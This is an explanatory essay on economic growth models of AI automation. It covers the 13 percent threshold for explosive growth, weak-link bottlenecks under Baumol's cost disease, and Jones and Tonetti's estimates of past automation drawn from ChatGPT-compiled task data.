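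- In production, labour has an exponent of 1−α, which is also its share of income, so output at first rises by (1−α) f_Y percent. Some of the extra output becomes ordinary capital, which raises output again. All these rounds of investment together multiply the first effect by 1/(1−α), so output ends up f_Y percent higher.
- General technology improves by r_A f_A percent. After the same rounds of investment, output is r_A f_A/(1−α) percent higher.

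If spending on chips keeps pace with output, machine labour rises by the sum of these effects. Growth accelerates by itself when the original 1 percent comes back as more than 1 percent:

f_Y + r_S f_S + r_H f_H + r_A f_A/(1−α) > 1

The condition depends on the sum of the automated share in production and the automated share in each kind of research, with each research share multiplied by its returns. General research counts for more because better technology also leads to more capital. Davidson and colleagues put the same condition in terms of money, saying that a dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

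The left side measures the strength of the loops. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this model, give a general rule for calculating this strength: multiply the elasticities along each loop, then add the results. At a strength of 0.5, a 1 percent rise in machine labour brings another half a percent, then a quarter, and the total approaches 2 percent. At any strength below 1, the total is 1/(1 − strength) percent. Above 1, each round is bigger than the last and growth becomes hyperbolic, which is what Davidson and colleagues mean by explosive.

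### Where the 13 percent comes from

For general technology, the model uses r_A = 0.32, and for hardware r_H = 5, both from the research productivity estimates by Bloom and colleagues. For software it uses r_S = 1, a more contested figure. Labour's share of income is 0.6, so general research counts for 0.32/0.6, or 0.53. If machines do the same share f of tasks everywhere, the condition becomes

f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53) > 1

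The bracket adds up to 7.53, and 1/7.53 is 13 percent. The other thresholds follow in the same way.

| Where machines do a share f of the tasks | Strength of the loops | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | 7.53 f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 f | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 5 f | 20% |
| Production and general research | 1.53 f | 65% |
| Software research alone | f | 100% only reaches the threshold |
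| General research alone | 0.53 f | Out of reach |

Without any improvement in AI's own technology, machines would have to do about two thirds of all tasks for explosive growth, as the row for production and general research shows. Progress in software and chips lowers that share to 13 percent, and chips account for most of the difference.

According to the column, automating a task in hardware research brings explosive growth about ten times closer than automating a task in final goods production. The formula gives a ratio of five. Ten is roughly the ratio between hardware research and general research (5/0.53, or 9.4), so the column's figure may come from that comparison by mistake.

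With a fixed stock of chips, fully automating software research alone accelerates progress toward a singularity only if r_S is above 1, the same condition as for automating research but not production. At exactly 1, software improves by a constant percentage each year, and below 1, the improvement fades. No available measurement of r_S is precise enough to show which would happen. But five percent automation in the other three sectors adds 0.33 to the strength of the loops, which lowers the threshold for r_S to 0.67.

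Growth would speed up well before the threshold. Counting all the rounds of feedback, the effect of extra machine labour is 1.6 times its initial size when machines do 5 percent of tasks everywhere, 4 times at 10 percent and more than 10 times at 12 percent. Davidson and colleagues calculate that 8 percent automation would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Going from 8 to 13 percent would then take the economy from doubled growth to growth with no steady rate.

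Thirteen percent automation is also a more demanding condition than it sounds. Machines have to do those tasks themselves, rather than help workers do them, and their work has to expand as machine labour grows. With σ = 1, if firms pay for machine work according to what it adds to output, 13 percent of their total labour spending goes to it, or about 8 percent of national income (0.13 × 0.6). The condition also requires the same share of automation in research, including the parts of chip research that involve physical experiments.

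### How soon the simulations reach a singularity

Davidson and colleagues simulate several combinations of automated shares. The strengths in this table follow from the formula above.

| Automation | Strength of the loops | Years until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All of software research, 5% of other tasks | 1.33 | About 6 |
| 20% of tasks in every sector | 1.51 | About 9 |
| 15% of tasks in every sector | 1.13 | About 16 |

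(The paper's main text swaps the dates for 15 and 20 percent. Its figure caption has them as they are here, and in this model more automation cannot delay the singularity.)

The singularity comes earliest with full automation of software research, even though the feedback loops in that case are not the strongest. Software progress starts out much faster than progress in chips or general technology, and full automation puts all of the growing machine labour to work on it. With λ = 1 and r_S = 1, the growth rate of software then rises in proportion to total computing. Under 20 percent automation, people still do most of the software research, which slows it, so more of the acceleration must come from chips and output, which start slowly.

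The six years begin once machines do all software research, and the simulation does not predict when that will happen. The singularity also occurs in machine labour before it shows up in output. If machines do 5 percent of production, output grows 5 percent as fast as machine labour, even when ordinary capital keeps pace. To add 30 points to annual output growth through production alone, machine labour would have to grow about 400-fold a year. In the model, it grows that fast only late in the six years. Until then, AI could improve spectacularly while the economy grows moderately.

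These dates depend on fast starting rates. In the baseline, software research effort grows 110 percent a year. At r_S = 1, software improves at the same rate, tripling every year if growth compounds continuously. This matches the column's estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. But no human workforce could triple every year. Research effort can grow this fast only if it consists largely of computing, and the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022.

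Chip spending has grown this fast partly because companies moved money into AI from other uses. In the economic loop, the money for chips comes from growing output instead. If companies run out of money to move before growing output can fund much chip spending, research effort will grow more slowly than in the baseline. Halving all the starting growth rates would double the time to the singularity, from 6 years to 12 and from 16 to 32. The delay would be smaller if only software research slowed down.

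A lower estimate of past growth in research effort could have the opposite effect and bring the singularity sooner. If software efficiency really tripled every year while effort grew by less than 110 percent, each unit of effort achieved more than the model assumes, and r_S would be above 1. So it matters whether research effort will grow more slowly from now on or was already growing more slowly than the model assumes.

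The simulations also use investment rates that Davidson and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. The investment rate isn't part of the condition that gives the 13 percent threshold, but it does affect the dates, because an economy that buys fewer chips takes longer to complete the economic loop. So the six-year result is better evidence that a partly automated economy could accelerate than of how long the acceleration would take.

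### What the low threshold depends on

Chip research supplies 5 of the 7.53 in the formula. That estimate comes from decades in which human engineers made transistors smaller, and Davidson and colleagues assume that it also holds for AI researchers. It may not, because Bloom and colleagues measured effort by research spending, which paid for laboratories and equipment as well as engineers. An AI system that does a fifth of the engineers' work may therefore replace much less than a fifth of the effort that produced r_H = 5. Future improvements in chips may also be harder to find than those between 1971 and 2014.

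The thresholds change as follows if r_H is lower and everything else stays the same.

| r_H | Equal automation everywhere | Software and hardware research | Hardware research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% only reaches the threshold |
| 0.32 | 35% | 76% | Out of reach |

Even if chips were as hard to improve as technology in general, machines would need to do only 35 percent of tasks across the economy. The 13 percent figure is therefore sensitive to how hard chips are to improve, but growth could still accelerate without full automation under this assumption about chips. The labour share has a smaller effect, since lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 moves the threshold by a fraction of a percentage point.

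The assumption that σ = 1 matters much more. Suppose machines do 13 percent of the tasks in production and machine labour increases a million-fold, while human work and ordinary capital stay constant. If output depended only on the full set of tasks, it would rise about sixfold at σ = 1 and keep rising with more machine labour. At σ = 0.5, it could never rise by more than 15 percent, because the other 87 percent of tasks would limit it. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important to the economics of AI, but find that explosive growth is still possible if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

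In the model with σ = 1, growth still accelerates if automation stops at 13 percent of tasks, because the automated tasks keep the same weight in output however cheap they become. With σ below 1, a fixed set of automated tasks matters less and less as machine labour becomes abundant. The low threshold therefore assumes an economy without weak links, and is not a forecast of what happens when AI reaches 13 percent of tasks.

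Another assumption is that better software helps every sector equally. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding improvements that score well on AI research benchmarks, from the broad capabilities that other work requires. AI systems could become far better at optimizing software without becoming much better at chip design or medicine. Software progress would then raise M in software research but not elsewhere. In the six-year simulation, the loops pass the threshold only because software gains also produce labour for other sectors. If those gains are narrow, the result could change even if r_S = 1 is right.

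In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives a reason the model may be too cautious. S measures how efficiently an AI system can do a given amount of work, so the model describes a growing number of workers whose ability stays the same. He calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. AI researchers could also try to make their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was more worthwhile than making them more efficient. Ord therefore regards such models as something of a lower bound on what AI research could achieve. But greater intelligence would not remove the need for experiments or factories, which the σ = 1 version leaves out.

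### Why passing the threshold does not set the speed

Davidson and colleagues note that if the loops are only slightly stronger than the threshold requires, output may take many decades to reach the singularity. Software research on a fixed stock of chips is the simplest example. When machines do all of it and λ = 1, the exponent Φ in the equation for hyperbolic growth is 2 − 1/r_S, so the time to the singularity is

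T = 1/((1 − 1/r_S) × g)

where g is the rate at which software improves at the start. The table uses two starting rates, the 110 percent of the baseline and the 35 percent a year at which transistor counts grew under Moore's law.

| r_S | Years if growth starts at 110% | Years if growth starts at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 17 |
| 1.05 | 19 | 60 |
| 1.01 | 92 | 289 |

All these cases are past the threshold, with singularities anywhere from 2 to 289 years away. Over the next decade, though, the starting rate can matter more than whether the economy is past the threshold. At r_S = 0.9 and a starting rate of 110 percent, software progress slows every year, yet software still becomes about 1,300 times more efficient within a decade. A technology with r_S = 1.2 that starts out improving by 5 percent a year eventually reaches a singularity, but improves only 1.7-fold in its first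 ten years.

Ord also questions whether passing the threshold implies a singularity at all. It does in the usual equation, with its constant exponent Φ, but other equations behave differently. If

Ṡ = S × log(S)

the growth rate rises forever, but S is finite at every date. The time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/Ṡ over all higher values of S, and here that integral is infinite. Such growth can still be extraordinarily fast. With time in years, a technology that starts at 10 would reach about 500 after one year, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three. The lack of a singularity would be of little comfort to anyone living through those years. It does mean that the dates in the simulations depend partly on a choice of equation that past data, which cover much slower growth, can hardly test.

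A more practical difficulty is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, which Ord calls the generation time. Suppose each AI system takes six months to build its successor. Capability then stays finite at every date, even if each successor is a thousand times better than the last and the gains keep growing. A singularity requires the generations to become shorter. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a year. Ord expects a period of accelerating growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

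In the simulations by Davidson and colleagues, feedback has no minimum delay. That may be a fair approximation while the loops take months and growth is moderate, but it fails close to the singularity, when machine labour would have to multiply within days. Software developers can sometimes put an improvement to use within hours. The economic loop is slower, because a company has to earn the money for new chips, then manufacture and install them, before the chips can do any research. The simulation is therefore least reliable in the final stretch of the six years, when most of the growth occurs.

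## Why scarce human tasks could keep growth slow

The 13 percent threshold assumes σ = 1. If σ is below 1, scarce human work limits output however fast machines improve. The economists who make this argument mostly accept that AI will keep improving quickly, but they doubt that this implies fast growth.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how sectors where productivity rises slowly become more expensive compared with the rest of the economy, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Farming is the usual example of a sector where productivity rose quickly. Machines let a few farmers grow far more food, and food became cheap, but people did not want to eat ten times as much. They spent a smaller share of their income on food and a larger share on services such as teaching and nursing, where productivity rises slowly.

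The economy's growth rate is an average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by what people spend on each. A sector that improves fast therefore loses weight in the average. Suppose productivity grows 5 percent a year in one sector and 1 percent in another, people initially spend half their income on each, and σ is 0.5.

| Year | Productivity of the fast sector (start = 1) | Its share of spending | Growth of the whole economy |
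|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 12 | 27% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 148 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 22,000 | 2% | 1.1% |

Total growth falls towards 1 percent, although the fast sector never slows. If σ were above 1, people would spend more and more on the fast sector instead, and total growth would rise towards 5 percent.

Computing fits the pattern in the table. According to slides by Charles Jones, information technology has accounted for only about 3 to 4.5 percent of US value added since 1985, because rapidly falling prices outweighed its much wider use.

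Coey (2025) argues in an essay on the cost-disease argument that slow total growth can accompany enormous change. After 100 years in the essay's example, people consume 35 times as much from the fast sector and nearly 5 times as much from the slow one. Coey thinks the important question is how much AI will raise productivity in each sector, and that worrying about total growth is mostly a distraction. That seems right for living standards, but the dispute over explosive growth is about total growth.

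### When automation keeps growth steady

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combined Baumol's idea with automation. (Their paper became a book chapter in 2019, and Davidson and colleagues built on its σ = 1 version.) The economy has a large number of equally important tasks. Machines do a share f of them and people do the rest. Capital K spreads evenly over the machine tasks and labour L over the human ones, so output is

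Y = A [f (K/f)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f) (L/(1−f))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

One might expect automation to work like an improvement in machines. With σ below 1, it works like an improvement in labour. When machines take over a task, the people who did it move to the remaining human tasks, and those are the ones holding output back. The machines spread more thinly, but that matters little if they are plentiful. Once they are very plentiful, output is roughly

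Y ≈ A L (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, halving the human share of tasks quadruples output. Output doubles because each remaining human task has twice as many workers, and doubles again because only half as many tasks limit output.

Charles Jones uses radiology to show how making one task in a job cheaper can make the others more valuable. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. There are more radiologists now than there were then, and they earn more. Reading scans is only one of several tasks in their job. Jones thinks Uber drivers will fare worse, because a self-driving car does the whole job.

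Now suppose that every year machines take over a constant fraction q of the tasks that people still do. The human share shrinks at the rate q, and in the long run output grows at

g = q/(1−σ)

With q = 1 percent and σ = 0.5, growth is 2 percent a year, about the historical American rate. Starting from no automation, machines do 63 percent of tasks after a century and 95 percent after three, but they never do all of them. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, labour still earns about two thirds of income in the long run, even though the share of tasks done by people approaches zero. So steady growth is compatible with more than a century of automation, and could be compatible with a great deal more.

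This path requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress, a weakness that Aghion and colleagues acknowledge. Machines also get better at tasks they already do, as when the tractor replaced the plough. When Aghion and colleagues add such improvements to the model, growth generally accelerates, capital's share of income rises, or both.

Jones and Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, found a way around this (the Jones here is Benjamin, Charles's co-author on the earlier model). They let machines improve at old tasks while also taking over new ones, and with σ below 1 these advances push capital's share of income in opposite directions. In the task model, with m for the quality of machines,

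capital's share / labour's share = (f/(1−f))^(1/σ) × (mK/L)^(−(1−σ)/σ)

If σ = 0.5, machines do half of all tasks, and mK/L = 2, capital earns half as much as labor, or a third of total income. If machines become twice as good at the same tasks, the price of their work falls, as the price of food did, and capital's share drops to 20 percent. Capital's share returns to a third only if machines take over more tasks, raising f from 50 to 59 percent. Jones and Liu call these opposing effects a "tug of war". When the effects balance, growth and income shares stay constant, even if automation is far from complete. A stable capital share is therefore poor evidence that little automation is happening.

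Research can follow the same pattern. Aghion and colleagues divide the idea production function into tasks as well. If machines take over a batch of research tasks and then no more, technology ends up higher but its long-run growth rate doesn't change. If they keep taking over a fraction q of what is left, the effect is the same as hiring more researchers every year:

g_A = r × (g_L + q/(1−σ))

Here g_L is the growth rate of the number of human researchers. At σ = 0.5, a q of 2 percent has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 4 percent a year, which is close to the rate at which American research effort has grown. Automation could thus replace population growth as the source of steady progress without causing explosive growth. The equation holds only while research has enough machines that people remain the scarce input. With r at 0.32, better technology alone would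 not raise output enough to supply that many machines, so output must also grow for some other reason, such as automation in production.

### What a singularity requires

Aghion and colleagues also found that at σ = 1, partial automation can be enough for a singularity. The last step of their published proof was wrong, but Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. With σ below 1, a singularity requires machines to do every task. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the extreme case. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

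Even with superintelligence, physical tasks could still limit growth. Aghion and colleagues split the economy into cognitive and physical tasks and imagine an AI that improves itself until its cognitive ability is infinite. If physical tasks are essential, output becomes infinite only if the AI can also improve physical work without limit. They model a case in which it can, but note that one could just as well assume physical productivity has a maximum. The fastest computer of 2016 did about 10^11 times as many operations per second as Britain's wartime Colossus, but power plants became only modestly more efficient over that period, and thermodynamics limits further gains.

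An economy that runs short of power can build more plants, but it can't build more people to do the tasks that need humans. If machines do every task, output can still grow as fast as investment adds machines, even if some of them stop improving, and that could be very fast. A task that machines can't do at all limits growth much more tightly, at least until land, fuel or some other fixed resource runs short.

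Growth could also slow if innovations are replaced before firms earn back what they spent on them. In another model by Aghion and colleagues, each innovation takes two steps, and machines can do only the first. As machines get faster, innovations are replaced sooner, so firms have less reason to pay for the human step. In the limit, nobody pays for it and growth falls to zero. This result depends on firms funding the research, so public funding could presumably counteract it.

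### What infinitely good machines would add

The size of a weak link's effect follows from the share of costs that goes to the other tasks. Suppose machines become infinitely good at some set of tasks, and let s be the share of total costs that now goes to that set. Writing k = (1−σ)/σ, the formula for output becomes

Y^(−k) = P + Q

where P adds up the terms for the tasks that machines will perfect and Q adds up the rest. In a competitive economy a task's share of costs equals its share of this sum, so Q = (1−s) Y^(−k). When the perfected tasks have infinite output, P falls to zero, because the exponent is negative. If everything else stays the same, new output Y′ satisfies

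Y′^(−k) = (1−s) Y^(−k)

and therefore

Y′/Y = (1/(1−s))^(1/k) = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the gain from infinitely good, free software would be a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent, which is about one year of normal growth. Balsinde (2026) reports the same 2 percent figure in a summary of a talk by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti.

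For cognitive work as a whole, Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes a gain of 19 percent from Charles Jones's essay. The formula gives that number if cognitive work makes up a third of costs and σ is 0.3. The blog, however, describes cognitive work as half of all inputs, which would give 35 percent at the same σ. Other values of σ give very different answers.

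| σ | Gain from perfect software (s = 2%) | Gain from perfect cognitive work (s = one third) | The same, if the people and machines it frees move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 406% |
| 0.9 | 20% | about 38-fold output | about 58-fold output |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

As σ approaches 1, the exponent σ/(1−σ) goes to infinity and the ceiling disappears. At σ = 1, making machines M times better multiplies output by M^s, so with s = 1/3, a million-fold improvement in cognitive work would raise output 100-fold.

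The formula assumes that people stay in their current tasks, while the last column lets them move. If machines did all cognitive work at no cost, the people who now do it could take up the remaining tasks. With a third of all inputs free to move, each remaining task could get 50% more, which multiplies output by a further 1/(1−s), or 1.5. Not every accountant would make a good plumber, so the true gain probably lies between the columns. At σ = 0.3, the gain is four times as large with free movement as without it.

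These are one-time gains. Spread over twenty years, 19 percent adds 0.9 points to annual growth and 238 percent adds 6.3 points. Neither would be explosive, but 6.3 points alone would be faster growth than the United States has ever sustained. The calculation covers only the direct effect and leaves out whatever perfect cognitive machines would discover, including ways to automate physical work. Advocates of explosive growth expect most of the effect to come from such discoveries.

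### Three long-run cases

Long-run growth depends on what happens to the tasks people still do. The table assumes σ is below 1. In the top and bottom rows, automation is the only source of progress.

| Human tasks in the long run | Output |
|---|---|
| Machines never learn some of them | Rises to a ceiling and stops |
| Machines learn all of them by some date | No longer depends on labour, and growth can explode if technology keeps improving |
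| Their share shrinks towards zero but never gets there | Grows steadily at q/(1−σ) |

The ceiling in the top row can be extremely high. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, where σ is 0.5 and machines do 90 percent of tasks, the ceiling is 100 times the starting output. At 99 percent, it is 10,000 times. If people kept only one of 1,000 equally important tasks, it would be a million times, because everybody could work on that one task. A single essential human task rules out a singularity, but growth can still be explosive on the way to the ceiling, provided the economy can build machines fast enough to do all the tasks they are able to do.

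In the bottom row, growth is steady but could still be fast. At σ = 0.5, a q of 5 percent gives growth of 10 percent a year. If q is higher still, the economy can't build machines as quickly as new tasks become automatable, so investment, rather than q, determines the growth rate.

The top and bottom rows would also be hard to tell apart for a long time. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, they need 230 years to reach 90 percent. Until then, an economy where automation will stop at 90 percent looks the same as one where it will never stop. For this century, the case for slow growth depends much more on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks than on whether some task can never be automated.

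### Weak links inside research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the same reasoning to a laboratory that spends a fixed budget on a range of tasks, some of which machines do. He mostly uses σ = 0.5, a value he takes partly from an earlier study of how research teams combine their members. Salaries make up about two thirds of research spending in rich countries, which leaves at most a third for machines, broadly defined to include microscopes, buildings and materials.

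If all of these became infinitely productive, research would go (1/(1−⅓))², or 2.25, times as fast. The exponent is 1/(1−σ), as in the last column of the table above, because the laboratory can move the money it saves to its human tasks. But AI doesn't make a particle accelerator cheaper to run, and if it could do only half of the non-human tasks, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

AI makes a much larger difference when it takes over work from human researchers. Benjamin Jones assumes that machines already do half of all research tasks and then asks what happens as they take over more. The limits below assume infinitely good machines and σ = 0.5.

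| Share of today's human research tasks that machines take over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| All | No limit |

He calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. However good the machines are, they have to take over a little more than half of the human tasks to do that. If they take over 60 percent, they have to become about 100 times more productive than they are now, and if they take over 80 percent, about 10 times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By this calculation, millions of such geniuses would not speed up a field tenfold if they could do less than half of what its human researchers do.

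The value of σ largely explains why Davidson and colleagues reach such different conclusions. In their model, 1 percent more machine labour raises research effort by a constant f percent. At σ = 0.5, it raises research effort by s percent, where s is the fraction of research spending that goes to machines, and s shrinks as machines improve.

Benjamin Jones expects large differences between fields. AI might enormously speed up pure mathematics and software design, which consist almost entirely of thinking, while drug development and particle physics have to wait for experiments. His multiples describe the speed-up per dollar at the moment the machines arrive. If ideas then get harder to find, progress slows again. But he assumes that laboratories have fixed budgets, and a society that got several times as much discovery per dollar might well spend more on it.

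Uneven progress across fields creates what he calls a double bottleneck. Suppose productivity grows 1 percent a year everywhere, and AI then makes it grow ten times as fast in sectors that account for half of all spending. Total growth jumps from 1 to 5.5 percent. But at σ = 0.5, Baumol's cost disease shrinks the fast sectors' share of spending to under a tenth within 50 years, and total growth falls back to 1.9 percent. To keep growth high, AI would have to speed up research in nearly every field.

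Benjamin Jones doesn't regard a modest acceleration as a disappointment. If AI only raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as well off as today, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

### Accelerating, but slowly

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones accepts both the feedback loop and the weak links. He thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. But large gains require machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links, and he expects that to take a long time.

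A large part of his reason for patience is that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. He also takes seriously the gloomier possibility that growth would have slowed without those inventions, and that AI is only the latest one to keep it going. Conversable Economist, whose author is managing editor of the journal that published the essay, adds that land, natural resources and the slow adjustment of organisations and politics could also be weak links.

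The historical argument is incomplete because AI systems doing research might work on automating whichever task had become the bottleneck, which earlier machines could not do. A better tractor, for example, does not help automate a farm's bookkeeping. Charles Jones includes a version of this feedback in his account, in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. When he and Tonetti simulate the process with historical data, growth accelerates, but only gradually in the case closest to past experience.

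He also thinks weak links may make the dangers of AI arrive sooner. Raising output requires progress on nearly every link, but breaking a single one can do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to national income, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Even if AI's effects come slowly, he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

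## What the weak-link model predicts when fitted to US history

To see how fast weak links disappear, Jones and Tonetti used American data since 1950 to estimate how quickly machines have taken over tasks and how much growth this produced. They put the estimates into a model in which machines also help produce ideas, and simulated the coming decades. In the simulations, if AI continues past patterns, growth speeds up so slowly that few people would notice before 2060. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income in the model can become infinite within 40 years.

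The numbers in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) have changed from draft to draft. The newest version is a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper dated 23 November 2026. Figures given without a date come from version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, whose title page carries a warning that the numbers may change.

### Three kinds of productivity

In the accounting, the output of a single task is

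y = m K + h L

A firm assigns K machines and L workers to each task. Each machine produces m units of output and each worker produces h, where m and h differ across tasks and change over time. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ = 0.3, so the tasks are weak links. A third productivity term, Z, multiplies the combined output of all tasks. It covers changes that aren't specific to any task, such as better products or a worse use of resources.

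Firms hand a task to machines once machines can do it more cheaply than people, and Jones and Tonetti assume that they never hand it back. TFP growth is then

g_TFP = (g_Z + g_h) + s × (g_m − g_h)

where g_m and g_h are the average growth rates of m and h, and s is capital's share of income. The first bracket is how fast TFP would grow if machines improved no faster than people. The rest is the boost from machines improving faster, which applies only to the tasks machines already do.

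The equation has no term for automation itself. A firm switches a task to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much economic growth comes from new firms such as Apple. A new firm adds very little in its first year, and whether its later growth counts as a result of its entry is a matter of definition.

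### How much faster machines improved

No statistical office records m or h, so Jones and Tonetti work backwards from wages, profits and output. These give the effective productivity of labour as a whole, which grew 2.3 percent a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. Some of that growth came from automation, which concentrates workers on the remaining human tasks. If machines take over a fraction q of the remaining human tasks each year, this adds at least q/(1−σ) to the growth of labour's productivity. What is left over limits the first bracket:

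g_Z + g_h ≤ 2.3 − q/(1−σ)

With q estimated at 1.7 percent, the right side is 2.3 − 1.7/0.7, or about −0.1. TFP grew 1.2 percent a year and capital earned 35 percent of income. The gap between machines and people is therefore at least (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35, which is 3.6 points a year when calculated from unrounded figures. The gap is more than 3 points in all six sectors studied.

The words "at least" depend on an assumption that the tasks machines take over next use at least as much labour, on average, as the other tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that work people find hard, such as advanced mathematics, is often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines. If machines took over tasks that needed little labour, automation would have freed fewer workers than the formula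 assumes, and the true gap could be smaller. Jones and Tonetti note that future research could test the assumption.

The effective productivity of capital as a whole fell by 1.0 percent a year. This supports the general picture, because in a task model automation spreads machines more thinly across tasks, which lowers their effective productivity even if the machines themselves don't get worse. Alwyn Young found the same pattern in a 2025 study of American industries.

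### Asking ChatGPT which tasks machines do

The estimate of q depends on the automated share, f, for which no official series exists. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to study the history of each industry, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes reports.

They first asked it to list about 150 tasks essential to a sector. Each had to be a task that people could do and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did at ten-year intervals, and told it to use empirical sources on the industry and ignore macroeconomic models. The automated share is the simple average of these percentages across all tasks. The rates in this table are calculated from the shares for private business.

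| Year | Automated share | Remaining human tasks taken over each year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | |
| 1975 | 55% | 1.6% |
| 2000 | 72% | 1.9% |
| 2023 | 81% | 1.7% |

The automation rate hardly changed while computers and the internet spread through the economy. Those technologies may have only kept automation going at its old pace. Another possible explanation is that a language model filling in a column of percentages may produce a smoother series than the real one.

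Weighting all tasks equally is correct in the model because m and h already include each task's importance. But the result depends on how the list divides the work. If it splits paperwork into ten tasks and nursing into one, automation looks further advanced than if it does the opposite. The list also leaves out tasks that did not exist in 1950. Jones and Tonetti treat new methods as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, hand tools, an ox-drawn plough and a GPS-guided tractor are all ways of tilling the soil. If people have gained new tasks since 1950, the human share has fallen less than the estimate implies.

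In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. Their slides from that month mention Google's Gemini as a check, and in March they planned to repeat the queries many times to calculate margins of error. Repetition would show how consistent ChatGPT's answers are, but they could all be wrong in the same direction.

### What freezing automation in 1950 would have cost

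To measure the contribution of automation, Jones and Tonetti imagine that machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. As the tasks machines already did became cheaper, Baumol's cost disease would have reduced capital's share of income, s, to almost zero by 2023, when it was actually 42 percent. The boost from better machines is s × (g_m − g_h), so it would have almost disappeared too. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point lower than the actual 1.2 percent, a loss of 87 percent when calculated from unrounded figures.

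| Sector | Automation rate, q | Machines' lead over people, points a year | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, frozen in 1950 | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, frozen in 1950 | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, frozen in 1987 | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, frozen in 1987 | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade, frozen in 1987 | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and publishing, frozen in 1987 | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

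The loss is larger for private business than for the single industries mainly because the freeze starts 37 years earlier. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

The calculation assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as fast without new tasks to use them on, though Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would presumably have shifted. The 87 percent therefore describes what happened rather than estimating what would have happened without further automation.

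### How the results change with the assumptions

For private business, Jones and Tonetti report these alternatives.

| Assumption | Upper limit on g_Z + g_h | Machines' lead, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 1.1% | 0.1 points | Not reported |

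A loss of 134 percent means TFP would have fallen after 1950. That seems historically implausible, and may be a sign that σ = 0.5 does not fit well with the measured automation rate. Across this range of σ, though, machines improved considerably faster than people, and automation accounts for most of TFP growth.

Halving the automation rate weakens the result much more. The lower limit on the lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, which is too small to show that automation mattered. With capital's share at 42 percent, a lead of 0.1 points guarantees a loss of only about 0.04 points of growth a year. In software, the lower limit falls to −1.0. Machines may still have improved much faster than people, but the accounting would no longer prove it.

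If the 1950 figure is right, halving the rate means only that machines do about 64 percent of tasks today instead of 81 percent. Two careful historians could easily differ by that much about how much of retailing or office work counts as automated. Even a share of 70 percent would reduce the lead to about 1.3 points. The accounting gives good reason to think that growth depended on machines taking over new tasks, but its estimate of the size of the effect is only as reliable as ChatGPT's answers.

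### A model of the future

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function. Research uses ordinary output instead of a separate group of researchers, so any automation of production automates research to the same extent. They take λ = 1 and β = 3 from Bloom and colleagues, which makes the returns to research, r, one third. In the model, the economy invests 20 percent of output in machines, and the population grows 1 percent a year.

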